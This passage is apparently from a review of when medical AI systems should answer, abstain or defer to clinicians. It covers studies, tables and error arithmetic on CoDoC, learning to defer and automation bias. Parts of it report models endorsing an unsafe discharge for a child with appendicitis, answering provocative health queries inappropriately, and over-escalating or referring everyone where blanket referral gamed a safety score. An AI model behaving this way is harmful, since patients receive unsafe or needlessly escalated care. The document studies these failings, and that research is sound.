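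Newer models have the same problem. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested five models on exam questions with no correct option, 861 realistic health questions, and 191 queries that doctors wrote to provoke unsafe answers. The table shows how often each model answered inappropriately, with and without a prompt encouraging it to abstain, ask for details or send the patient to a doctor.

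| Model | Exam, no correct option | Health questions | Provocative queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64% → 42% | 21% → 16% | 74% → 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81% → 65% | 25% → 19% | 59% → 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% → 48% | 34% → 28% | 77% → 62% |
| Grok 3 | 75% → 29% | 24% → 16% | 90% → 76% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 78% → 53% | 45% → 38% | 91% → 82% |

Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the exam questions and best on the provocative queries, so a hospital can't use results on one kind of test to predict results on the other. One provocative query described a five-year-old with clear signs of appendicitis and asked for discharge notes with oral antibiotics. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 3 endorsed the discharge with and without the safety prompt, while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused.

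The failures on ordinary health questions were often milder. They were most common, at 73% to 96%, when a question lacked context but contained no sign of danger, compared with 5% to 36% when it lacked context but sounded urgent. In one of the non-urgent cases, a patient described trembling hands, and Grok 3 listed possible causes and gave interim advice before recommending a medical visit. Other language models scored the answers, so the exact rates are somewhat uncertain.

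### Asking a question first

In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) let three models (Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra) diagnose a patient, defer to a clinician or ask for more information. They showed each model 25%, 50%, 75% and then all of the record for each of 50 synthetic patients, for 200 tests per model. A model that asked picked one question from a list, received the true answer from the record, and then had to diagnose or defer.

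At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 tests. Qwen asked for more information in half of the tests where it already had the full record. Gemini did so in 6% and GPT in 2%.

Yang and Wu also compared Qwen's chosen questions with random ones from the same list. Qwen gave a diagnosis 68% of the time after its own question and 57% of the time after a random one, a difference that could be due to chance. Its diagnoses were no more accurate after its own questions (65% correct) than after random ones (67%).

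When Qwen could only diagnose or abstain, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. When it could also ask a question, the published rates imply 78 correct and 30 wrong. This small fall in errors is less encouraging than it looks because it came entirely from cases with the full record. Wrong diagnoses fell by seven in those cases, but many of Qwen's requests had no possible reply and so ended without a diagnosis. On incomplete records, where a question could have helped, wrong diagnoses rose by five.

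These results come from synthetic patients in a setup that allowed only one question, and GPT-5.6 Terra ran with its reasoning turned off. The three models are among the newest in this kind of research, but the research does not include the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

### Stated confidence on brain scans

Even if a model rarely abstains, a hospital could defer every answer whose stated confidence is below a threshold. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,888 single brain MRI slices, 1,206 from patients treated for glioma and the rest from healthy volunteers. The study used eight open-weight models, including Gemma-4-12B, the medical model MedGemma-4B and the reasoning model Qwen3.6-27B. Each model classified every slice as with or without a tumour or gross abnormality and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.

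On the patients' slices, no threshold gave any model a selective risk of 5% or less, even though the researchers searched for one after seeing the correct answers. With a 10% limit, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24.4% of the slices, and no other model could answer more than 2.5%. MedGemma-4B's stated confidence averaged 95%, but it missed more than half of the abnormal slices.

Confidence depended mainly on which answer the model gave. Gemma-4-12B averaged 97% when it said "yes" and 90.5% when it said "no", whether it was right or wrong. Let c be the stated confidence, z be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q be the share of "yes" answers. The covariance, which is positive when confidence tends to be higher on correct answers, then splits into two parts:

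Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q) · (mean c for "yes" − mean c for "no") · (PPV − NPV) + W

PPV and NPV are the positive and negative predictive values. W is the average covariance among answers of the same kind, so it measures whether confidence separates a correct "yes" from a wrong "yes". Without a useful W, the relationship between confidence and correctness depends on the patients. In the glioma group, Gemma's "yes" was right more often than its "no", so higher confidence went with correct answers. Among healthy volunteers, every "yes" was wrong, and the correlation between confidence and correctness was −0.82.

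A hospital could do slightly better by accepting every "yes" from Gemma, regardless of its confidence. With a 20% error limit, this rule covered 52% of the patients' slices, compared with 48% for the best confidence threshold. It would also fail in groups with fewer abnormal slices. About 17% of Gemma's "yes" answers were wrong in the glioma group, where 70% of slices were abnormal, but 81% would be wrong if only 10% were.

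The correct answers came from outlines that experts drew using several types of scan, so some abnormalities may not have been visible on the slice the model was given. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues repeated the test on four models, using only large lesions and normal slices far from any lesion, and again found no threshold that met the 5% limit.

Stated confidence has worked better with written descriptions. In *ConfTriage*, Islam, Abdaljalil and colleagues (2026) gave language models a one-sentence description of a lung nodule's size, position, shape and texture, and recalibrated their stated confidence that the nodule was cancerous. The language model classified 76.5% of cases and a specialised image model the rest, with a combined AUC of 0.92. Radiologists had already made the ratings used in the descriptions, so the system saves less work than if it had handled 76.5% of cases unaided.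 An earlier specialised image model reached an AUC of 0.957 on the same public collection.

### Damaged and hidden images

*Answer, Clarify, or Abstain*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested four medical vision-language models on chest X-rays, CT scans and photographs of the retina. The researchers corrupted the images, garbled the text or paired an image with the wrong text. Accuracy dropped sharply, and entropy, a measure of a model's uncertainty, was only weakly related to whether an answer was right.

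They propose that a system should request clarification when the input is damaged and abstain when the case itself is uncertain. For example, it would ask for a new image if an X-ray is blurred, but refer an ambiguous X-ray to a radiologist. To estimate reliability, they trained a small network on the model's internal activity and adapted it with fewer than 500 labelled examples. It separated right answers from wrong ones better than entropy did, by up to 6 to 8 points of AUC. Even with this better ranking, a hospital would still need to know how many cases the system can answer within its error limit.

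Changing the prompt can also make a model more cautious. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) covered the main skin lesion in 200 images and asked MedGemma-4B for a diagnosis. The model gave a diagnosis for 88% of the images, usually basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. When the prompt told it to describe the image before deciding, it abstained on 72%. Whether the new prompt is better overall depends on how often it also makes the model abstain when the lesion is visible.

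### Checking the evidence separately

A system can also check the evidence before it lets the model answer. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Confident but unsupported*, asked five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, about the risk of liver injury from 47 drugs. The researchers' collection of abstracts contained no direct evidence for 38 of these drugs. When given only the names of those 38, the models abstained 5% to 33% of the time. When the prompt included the collection and told the models to abstain if it contained no direct evidence, all five abstained on all 38.

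Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this shows the models obeying a rule, and that they did not have to recognise a lack of evidence themselves. The rule also depends on the quality of the search behind it. A later check found direct evidence for five more drugs, so the original collection had covered only 9 of the 14 drugs with such evidence. Not every answer given without the abstracts was a mistake, because a model may have learned about a drug in training.

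Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, have the model judge the evidence instead. Their system interviews a patient, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. It uses Qwen3.5-4B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computer:

1. The model gathers the history, examination findings, laboratory results and scans, and reaches a diagnosis.
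2. The system hides the diagnosis and the reasoning, leaving only the evidence.
3. The same model rates the evidence on five levels, from "not sufficient at all" to "fully sufficient". The system reads the probability of each level, corrects for the model's ratings of blank records, and averages the result into a score between 0 and 1.
4. If the score is high enough, the system issues the diagnosis. Otherwise it defers to a clinician.

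Qiu and colleagues tested this on 551 simulated consultations built from real hospital records of seven acute conditions. Without deferral, 84.0% of the diagnoses were right. The table shows the results at 50% coverage.

| Signal | Correct among answered cases | Consultations run per case |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 89.8% | 1 |
| Agreement across five runs | 98.9% | 5 |
| Evidence sufficiency | 98.9% | 1 |

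Deferring half the cases based on evidence sufficiency caught 85 of the 88 wrong diagnoses. When the model instead wrote a probability directly, it gave more than 60% of cases either 1.0 or 0.95, so no threshold could cleanly select half the cases.

The check scores the evidence with the diagnosis hidden, so it can't detect a wrong conclusion drawn from good evidence. In one case of gallstones with an inflamed gallbladder, the evidence scored 0.853 and passed, but the model diagnosed biliary colic, a milder condition. Four repeat runs on the same ultrasound findings all gave the right diagnosis.

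### What local certification covers

Before using the system, a hospital runs it on 120 to 300 of its own cases with known diagnoses and sets the threshold so that the system would answer half of them. The hospital can then use single consultations if the lower 95% confidence bound on the share of correct answers is at least 95%. If single consultations don't meet that standard, the hospital tests agreement across five runs against it. If that also fails, the system defers every case to a clinician while the hospital investigates the cause and recalibrates.

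With 300 cases, about 150 receive an answer, and the bound allows at most three errors among them. The hospital fixes the 50% share in advance, so the system doesn't get many chances to pass by luck, as it would if the hospital searched through many thresholds. It still gets two chances, one with single consultations and one with five runs.

The certificate covers the average share of correct diagnoses among answered cases. It applies only to one model, one threshold, and patients like those in the calibration set. Like the statistical guarantees described earlier, it weights all errors equally and does not cover treatment. Qiu and colleagues simulated the process by drawing 200 random calibration sets from each of four collections.

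| Cases | Correct among answered half, single run | Result of certification |
|---|---|---|
| Seven acute conditions | 98.9% | Single run passed in 98% of draws |
| Acute abdominal pain | 96.7% | Single run passed in 17.5%, five runs in another 82% |
| Liver cancer | 98.9% | Single run passed in 28%, all cases deferred in 72% |
| Nine specialties | 55.5% | All cases deferred in every draw |

For abdominal pain, 3.5% of draws produced a certificate even though accuracy on the remaining cases was below 95%. Across the nine specialties, the system failed even when the researchers lowered the standard to 90% and replaced the diagnosing model with the larger DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which was right on 86.1% of answered cases. Repeating the consultation didn't help the small model much, because it often reached a different wrong diagnosis each time.

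The liver result shows that certification can also fail because the sample is small. With 120 calibration cases, the system answers about 60, and the bound then allows no errors. The system made only one error among the 91 liver cases it answered, but a calibration set that included that error would fail certification.

There are other reasons to be cautious about the liver cases. All 91 had the more common of the two cancers in the sample, and a simple keyword search of the imaging reports was as accurate overall as the model. When the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions from the records, the model's accuracy on the cases it answered fell to 94.5%, and without any imaging it fell to 84.6%. Running the model five times did not fix this, because it tended to repeat the same mistake when the evidence was missing.

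All of these tests used past records. In the three collections with simulated consultations, the same small model also simulated the patient. It graded the final diagnoses too, although a separate model's grades matched 99.5% of its grades on the seven acute conditions.

### Referring everyone

A system that defers every case makes no errors of its own, and a badly designed safety test can give it a perfect score. *IyàwóBench* (Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 200 invented patients with fever at Nigerian health centres. The models had to choose between immediate referral, same-day referral and treatment on site. The safety score was the share of the 100 emergencies that a model did not assign to treatment on site.

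All six models scored 100% for safety. Two of them almost never gave an answer in the required format and got only one or two of the 200 patients right, but an unreadable answer still counted as safe. Always choosing immediate referral would also score 100% for safety and would be right for half of the patients, a higher share than two of the other models achieved, Llama 3.3 70B (43%) and Llama 3.1 8B (39%). Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not measure unnecessary referral.

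Tests that measure unnecessary escalation often find a lot of it. In *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), most models escalated care unnecessarily more often than physicians did. *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026) studied telephone triage, where a nurse decides whether a caller needs an ambulance, an appointment or care at home. When language models made this decision directly, they chose too urgent a level of care in up to 44% of cases. The researchers then had the model select the guideline that nurses use and work through its questions. On a subset of cases, this reduced the rate from up to 50% to at most 2%, and the system still rarely chose too low a level of care.

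*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* suggests using pairs of cases, one with enough information to answer and one without, to distinguish good judgement from blanket caution. A useful system answers only the complete case. In a similar check by Handler and colleagues, models given health questions with enough context asked for details or referred the patient only 3.5% of the time on average, with or without the safety prompt. On the exam questions, however, Grok 3's large fall in inappropriate answers came with fewer correct answers to the answerable questions.

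## When does passing a case to a clinician lower total error?

Deferring a group of cases lowers total error only if the clinician gets fewer of those cases wrong than the model would. Overall accuracy is not enough to determine this, because a clinician who makes more errors than the model across all patients may still make fewer on the deferred cases, and the reverse can also happen.

If coverage is c, then

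total error = c × selective risk + (1 − c) × clinician's error rate on the deferred cases

A model working alone would give the same answers to the cases it now keeps, so the first term stays the same. In the second term, the model's own error rate on the deferred cases replaces the clinician's. The gain from deferral is the difference between the two totals:

gain = (1 − c) × (model's error rate on the deferred cases − clinician's error rate on them)

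In the thousand-case example, the model makes 80 errors, and 60 of them are among the 300 cases it defers. Its error rate on those cases is 20%, so deferring them lowers total error only if the clinician's error rate on them is below 20%. Suppose the clinician would make 100 errors if given all 1,000 cases.

| Arrangement | Model's errors | Clinician's errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 80 | 0 | 80 |
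| Clinician alone | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Least confident 300 deferred, clinician wrong on 15% | 20 | 45 | 65 |
| Least confident 300 deferred, clinician wrong on 22% | 20 | 66 | 86 |
| Random 300 deferred, clinician wrong on 10% | 56 | 30 | 86 |

Every row but the first uses the same clinician, whose overall error rate is 10%. A hospital that knows only that rate cannot tell whether deferral will prevent 15 errors or add 6. Random deferral gives a weighted average of the model's 80 errors and the clinician's 100, so it can never do better than the model alone.

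The pair beats the clinician working alone only if the model also makes fewer errors than the clinician would on the cases it keeps. In the 15% row, the clinician would make the other 55 errors on the 700 cases the model keeps, where the model makes 20. Both conditions hold, so the pair makes fewer errors than either one alone.

Even then, the hospital may be deferring too many cases. Suppose the 100 least confident cases contain 40 of the model's errors and the next 200 contain 20, while the clinician gets 15% of both groups wrong. Deferring only the first 100 leaves 40 errors by the model and 15 by the clinician, for a total of 55. Deferring all 300 gives 65, because the model gets only 10% of the next 200 wrong and the clinician gets 15% wrong. With the 22% clinician, deferring all 300 raises total error, but deferring only the first 100 lowers it to 62. The hospital should stop deferring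 at the confidence level where the model's and clinician's error rates cross, which is the lowest point of the curve on Konuk and colleagues' plot of total error against coverage.

Some research leaves out the clinician's errors. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) calculates an overall score that assumes every deferred patient receives the correct diagnosis. Under that assumption, total error in the example would be 20 whichever clinician read the cases, and the best policy would be to defer everyone. The paper's comparison of deferral rates does not depend on this assumption. For fluid around the lungs, its method deferred 36% of patients and an older method deferred 69%, and both performed equally well on the patients they did not defer.

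### Learning to defer

In learning to defer, developers train the system on the clinician's past decisions as well as the correct answers. Let p be the model's top probability for a case, q the clinician's chance of being right about it, and a the cost of asking, measured in errors. Answering costs 1 − p on average and deferring costs 1 − q + a, so the rule is

defer if q − a ≥ p

This is Chow's rule with a deferral penalty that varies from case to case. If asking the clinician adds a penalty of 0.05, the system defers when the model is 70% sure and the clinician has an 85% chance of being right. It answers when the model is 55% sure and the clinician has a 58% chance, because the clinician's 3-point advantage is smaller than the 5-point penalty for asking.

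The model's prediction for the second patient is little better than chance, and nobody checks it. Leaving it unchecked minimises total error, but could break a limit on selective risk, which is the error rate on the cases the model decides itself. A hospital that wants both low total error and a limit on selective risk has to impose that limit separately.

The system has to learn q and p from examples. Counting errors directly does not work for training, because a tiny change in the network usually leaves the count unchanged and gives no hint about which way to adjust. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, replaced the count with a smooth surrogate loss. Their network gives a score to each label and one more to the option "defer", and softmax turns these scores into shares that add up to one. For a case with true label y and clinician's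 answer m, the loss is

L = −log s(y) − 1[m = y] · log s(defer)

- **−log s(y)** is the ordinary training loss for a classifier. It is small when the true label has a large share.
- **1[m = y]** is 1 if the clinician was right and 0 if the clinician was wrong, so it switches the last part on or off.
- **−log s(defer)** is small when the option to defer has a large share.

If the clinician was wrong, only the first part remains, so the network just learns the label. If the clinician was right, the two parts conflict because the shares cannot both approach one.

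Over many similar cases, the smooth loss is lowest when each label's share is its true probability divided by 1 + q and the share for deferring is q divided by 1 + q, where q is the probability that the clinician is right. With two labels at 70% and 30% and a clinician who is right 85% of the time, the shares are 38% and 16% for the labels and 46% for deferring. Deferring has the largest share exactly when q exceeds the highest label probability, so minimizing the smooth loss leads to the same decision as minimizing the number of errors. Mozannar and Sontag call this consistency. The formula leaves out the cost of asking the clinician, which they say is easy to add.

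One could instead train one model to predict the diagnosis and another to predict whether the clinician will be right, then compare their predictions. This approach is also consistent, but the diagnostic model cannot specialise in cases the clinician finds hard. Suppose a simple model can learn to read either adults' or children's films well, but not both, and the clinician is excellent with adults. A model trained alone would have to fit both groups, while one trained to account for deferral can fit mainly the children's films. Mozannar and Sontag do this by adding a weight to the loss, which reduces the influence of cases the clinician gets right. In simulations with two such groups, this raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points over the two-model approach.

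The advantage was smaller with human answers. Online crowdworkers labelled small photographs with about 95.2% accuracy. The joint system reached 96.3% on the same photographs, but it deferred almost half of them. Its theory is also limited, because consistency assumes a network flexible enough to represent any rule. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* notes that these losses lack a stronger property, realizable H-consistency, which would ensure that training finds an error-free rule whenever the chosen type of network can express one.

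### CoDoC

Hospitals usually cannot retrain the diagnostic software they buy. Google's CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) adds a deferral rule to such software without retraining it. *Nature Medicine* published the study in 2023, and the preprint, *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2022), gives the method in detail. CoDoC uses the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the correct answer for each past case to estimate the scores at which the clinician tends to do better than the AI. It then defers new cases with those scores to a clinician.

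When the past cases include few cancers, many pairs of thresholds look equally good. CoDoC therefore smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores before it picks a range. On large datasets, this gave nearly the same results as a plain search for the best thresholds, but it did better with fewer than 1,000 past cases.

The largest test used mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Britain, and an arbitrator may settle disagreements. The table shows the results when CoDoC deferred to that whole process. The total errors in the fourth column are calculated from the published rates.

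| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Total error | Human reads per woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 4.4% | 2.1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 6.6% | 0 |
| CoDoC | 68.3% | 96.9% | 3.6% | 0.7 |

The AI performed worse than the radiologists overall, but the combination performed better than either alone and cut the radiologists' reading by two thirds. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, but the reduction is about a fifth when calculated from the specificities in the preprint (from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%).

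The CoDoC study also makes the stronger claim that CoDoC with a single reader was more accurate than double reading while using only 15% of one reader's workload. At that setting, CoDoC had a specificity of 96.5% and a sensitivity of 64.4%. Compared with double reading, it would have given about 100 fewer false alarms and missed about 13 more cancers. Total error counts a missed cancer and a false alarm equally, so it falls from 4.4% to 4.0%. With the penalties used earlier for Chow's rule (100 for a missed disease and 5 for a false alarm), the extra misses would add 1,300 to the total penalty and the avoided alarms would remove only about 500. The study treated the lower sensitivity as acceptable because its statistical test allowed a loss of up to five percentage points.

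In Dhaka, CoDoC helped decide which of about 24,000 people needed a sputum test for tuberculosis after a chest X-ray. Radiologists were less accurate overall than all five commercial AI products in the study. Deferring some films to them still reduced false positives by 5% to 15% for three of the products, but radiologists had to read films for one in every three or four people. Deferral brought no gain for the two best products.

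To find out why, the researchers let the rule defer in up to ten separate ranges of scores and gave it an unfair advantage by training it on the test answers. Even then it hardly improved on those two products. The radiologists were the better choice at almost no score, so no rule based on the AI's score alone could have met the condition for a gain. A hospital can run the same check on its own records before it pays for a deferral system.

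All the clinicians' decisions came from archives, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the settings as hypothetical. The calculation assumes that a radiologist who receives only deferred films would make the same decision on each one as before.

Deferral can add little when the model and the radiologists are both already accurate, as in a later system for liver scarring. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapted CoDoC to five stages of disease. The system deferred 36 of 192 patients to radiologists, and for 23 of them the final stage matched the tissue sample or came closer to it. On an index similar to the AUC but suited to ordered stages, the system scored 0.92, the model alone 0.90 and the radiologists alone 0.91. At a hospital in another city, the system scored 0.87, the same as the radiologists.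 Small gains are common because the advantage on deferred patients is multiplied by the share of patients deferred. If the system defers a fifth of patients, a 10-point advantage on them improves the total by 2 points.

### Tests with real readers

Most research on learning to defer simulates the clinician, for example by taking the correct answers and changing some of them at random. A simulated clinician has whatever strengths the programmer chose. Data from real clinicians are scarce because each case must include the image, the correct answer and the decision of a clinician who didn't know that answer.

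*Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) reports what it describes as the first test of the method on medical images with real readers' decisions. The study used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI assistance, and measured accuracy over 14 possible findings per X-ray. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, unaided radiologists 91.9% and radiologists with AI assistance 92.3%. Ordinary learning to defer, which chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist, reached 92.0%, the same as the AI alone.

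The new version adds a third option, deferring to a radiologist who also sees the AI's output. Accuracy rose to 97.5%, with 38.2% of decisions deferred. This large gain deserves some caution. The best version needed only the name of the finding to choose who should decide, so it amounts to a list assigning each of the 14 findings to the AI, the radiologist or the radiologist with AI. Such a list can add five points only if assisted radiologists are much better than both alternatives on some findings and much worse on others, and it is not obvious why they would be.

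The "radiologist" in this test was also a pooled opinion, which Sun and colleagues created because different combinations of up to ten radiologists had read each film. Pooled opinions are often more accurate than individual ones, and a hospital at night may have only one radiologist to ask. On two larger collections, both versions of deferral outperformed the AI alone and the readers alone, but the researchers had to simulate the assisted readings there.

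A simple network trained to predict who would be right also did better than one trained with a formal deferral loss. The mathematical guarantee for such losses applies to unlimited data, far more than the 324 films used.

### Choosing among several clinicians

Clinicians differ, so a system may also choose which clinician to ask. The usual extension of Mozannar and Sontag's loss gives the network one "defer" score for each clinician and rewards a high score when that clinician was right. *DeferredSeg* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) builds on this extension to divide a single image, so that a clinician corrects only the part of a tumour's outline that the model handles badly. Its experiments used synthetic experts and outlines that clinicians had drawn earlier.

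*MPD2-Router* (Zhan, 2026) applies multi-expert routing to glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve that doctors can often detect in photographs of the back of the eye. The router first decides whether to defer, then picks among 12 readers, excluding any unavailable for that case. It uses the AI's confidence, the shape of the optic nerve, the quality of the image and how unfamiliar the image looks. On 899 test photographs, accuracy rose from 75.5% for the AI alone to 96.0% with 43.7% of cases deferred.

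Much of that gain reflects how badly the AI did outside the collection it was trained on. On one of the other two collections, it was right only 49.1% of the time. The router raised accuracy there to 92.6%, but deferred four fifths of the photographs.

The improvement also came entirely from fewer false alarms. The published rates imply that false alarms fell from 211 to 21 while missed cases of glaucoma rose from 9 to 15. Zhan's measure of clinical cost falls by four fifths, but the reported figures are consistent with a penalty only a third higher for a missed case than for a false alarm. With the penalties from the CoDoC example, plus 1 for each deferral, the total penalty would be 1,955 for the AI alone and 1,998 for the router. The result therefore depends heavily on the penalties. This comparison does not show that routing fails, because a router trained with those penalties would make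 different choices.

Without a correction, a router tends to send nearly everything to the reader who looks best in the training data. One older method in Zhan's comparison gave 88% of its deferred cases to a single reader. Zhan's router penalises this, and its busiest reader received 25%. Removing the penalties barely changed accuracy in repeated training runs, so sharing out the cases did not reduce it much.

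Moderate limits on deferral also reduced accuracy only slightly. With no limit, the router deferred about 50% of cases and was 94.6% accurate on average. Accuracy was 94.2% when it deferred 34% of cases and 89.7% when it deferred 20%. A busy clinic might reasonably accept the 34% limit, which lowered deferral by about 16 percentage points and accuracy by less than half a point.

However, the evidence about individual readers is limited. Only five of the 12 had made glaucoma diagnoses in the source data, while the others had outlined parts of the optic nerve. No reader's diagnoses were available for the collection on which the AI did worst. Zhan filled gaps with pseudo-labels, which are decisions that a computer infers, so the router's success on that collection depends partly on how well they match what the readers would have decided.

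### A clinician's accuracy changes during the day

A deferral rule that treats the clinician's accuracy as fixed can start to raise total error if that accuracy falls during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, whose specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If the clinician's error rate on deferred cases in the thousand-case example rose from 15% to 22%, the same threshold would add 6 errors instead of preventing 15.

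One system estimates the clinician's current accuracy from recent deferred cases and defers less when that accuracy falls. It did better than a fixed rule on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy drifted over a working week. In practice, the system needs prompt feedback on whether each decision was correct. A biopsy result may take days and a missed cancer may take years to appear, so a hospital would often have only a colleague's second reading as feedback.

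Deferring cases can itself make a clinician less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a clinician's accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls as they decide more cases in the session, so each further deferral makes them slightly less reliable for the next patient. The paper's rule defers the cases where the clinician has the greatest advantage and keeps the number of deferrals within set limits. On tissue slides and other images, it beat methods that assume constant accuracy, but the researchers simulated the fatigue using curves they had chosen. In the slide test, the simulated pathologist's accuracy could fall steeply, from over 90% to between 60% and 70% within 100 images.

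### When the queue is full

Deferred cases also take up staff time. Suppose eight deferred films arrive per hour at random, and one radiologist needs an average of six minutes for each. In the standard model of a single queue, a film waits 24 minutes on average before the radiologist starts on it. If deferred films are harder to read and take an average of seven minutes each, the average wait becomes 98 minutes. *Queue & AI* describes the same effect, in which extra review time for AI-routed tasks pushes staff towards capacity and delays all their other work.

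The loss from deferring a case depends on how many cases are already waiting. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) work out the best rule for a language model backed by a limited team of experts. The system defers a case when the expected loss from a wrong answer exceeds the loss from adding the case to the queue, including the delay to everyone behind it, and defers nothing when the queue is full. If a longer queue raises the loss from adding a case from 0.1 to 0.3 times the loss from a wrong answer, the confidence the model needs to answer under Chow's rule falls from 90% to 70%.

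Lowering the confidence threshold when the department is busy minimises cost, but patients then receive less certain answers. A limit on selective risk that the hospital established with a 90% threshold would no longer hold at 70%. If the hospital keeps the threshold fixed, the waiting list grows instead. The hospital cannot promise a fixed error rate, a fixed waiting time and a fixed number of staff regardless of how many patients arrive, so it has to decide in advance which of the three it will allow to change.

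The system that Saketos and colleagues study learns whether an answer was right only if it defers the case, because nobody checks the others. A few lucky results could lead it to start accepting answers at a certain confidence level too early, and it would then stop collecting the evidence that could correct the mistake. To prevent this, their method assumes the lowest accuracy that the evidence so far makes plausible, so it defers more at first. On medical exam questions and other tests, accounting for the queue made a large difference when the experts were slow and none when they cleared each case before the next arrived. The study assumes that the experts are always right, so it measures the effect of delay but not the clinicians' own errors.

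### Cases that are hard for both

No rule for choosing between a model and a clinician can correct a case that both get wrong. If their errors in the thousand-case example were independent, both would be wrong on about 8 cases, and a perfect rule would leave only those errors. If the clinician were also wrong on 50 of the 80 cases the model gets wrong, even a perfect rule would leave 50 errors.

Clinicians and models are likely to make errors on the same cases because some images are hard for everyone. A blurred film or a very small tumour is as hard for a radiologist to read as it is for the model, and radiologists also did poorly in Kim and colleagues' gray zone. The model's low-confidence cases are often these hard images. If the clinician's error rate rises along with the model's, deferral may reduce total error only slightly, even when the confidence score ranks the model's errors very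 well. To predict the benefit, a hospital needs to measure both error rates at each level of confidence.

Passing a case to a clinician is more likely to lower total error when the clinician has information the model lacks, such as last year's scan or the patient's account of how long they have been coughing. In one of CoDoC's American tests, the radiologists could also look at three-dimensional breast images. CoDoC raised sensitivity in that test by 6.9 percentage points over the radiologists alone, or specificity by 3.2 points at a different setting, even though the AI had not been trained on patients from that centre.

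When neither the model nor the clinician can judge a case, it is more useful to send the patient for another test. In the Dhaka programme, the X-ray is used only to decide who should have a sputum test, so staff could send a patient with an unreadable film straight to that test. This uses up a test, but it avoids asking a radiologist to guess.

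## How do clinicians decide after the AI has deferred?

To estimate what deferral would achieve, researchers usually take past decisions that clinicians made without AI and insert them wherever the system defers. The CoDoC study did this with mammograms. Konuk and colleagues did it with ovarian ultrasound scans from 3,652 patients, using assessments by 66 doctors. On images from unfamiliar machines, their combined system scored about 4% higher than either the doctors or the AI on F1, a measure that reflects both missed cancers and false alarms. It also needed 75% less of the doctors' time.

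These calculations assume that clinicians who know the AI has deferred will decide exactly as they would without it. This matters because, in the thousand-case example, deferral became harmful when the clinician's error rate on deferred cases rose from 15% to 22%. Konuk and colleagues acknowledge that many ways of combining doctors and AI can be properly assessed only with new human decisions or a reliable simulation of them.

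### Automation bias

Developers have good reason to withhold doubtful predictions from clinicians, because people tend to follow them, which psychologists call automation bias. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes in a discussion of hiring software, covers both commission errors, in which people follow a wrong output, and omission errors, in which they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

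Commission errors can be large. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a 2023 study, led by Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan, that found predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by over 11 percentage points. Adding explanations barely helped, as accuracy still fell by about nine points. The Radiological Society of North America reports another study in which physicians were right 85% to 93% of the time when the AI's advice was correct and 24% to 26% of the time when it was wrong, depending on the kind of explanation. Some of that gap may arise because the AI tends to be wrong on harder cases.

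Hiding the AI's prediction when it defers is called prediction suppression. This prevents commission errors on the hidden predictions, because clinicians can't follow a wrong prediction they don't see. It could still lead to omission errors if clinicians pay less attention to a condition because the AI has given no opinion on it.

### A test with 259 clinicians

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested the assumption directly in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025, revised 2026). They recruited 259 clinicians from nine US states, nearly all of whom practised hospital medicine, to work through written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. The usual causes, alone or together, are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Their standard treatments are antibiotics,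 diuretics and steroids respectively.

Each clinician decided nine cases in an online survey:

1. The first three cases came without any AI.
2. The survey then introduced an AI tool that scored each of the three causes from 0 to 100, with scores of 50 or more meaning that the tool thought the condition was present.
3. For the last six cases, 125 clinicians saw every score. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were likely to mislead them.

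The AI only advised, and the clinicians decided on every condition themselves. Before continuing, those in the deferral group had to tick a statement that the tool might or might not have predicted that the patient had the condition, and that they should make their own assessment.

The main analysis covers the 28 predictions, out of 135, that the researchers had marked for withholding. Almost all of them were wrong.

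| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments | 40% | 55% | 41% |
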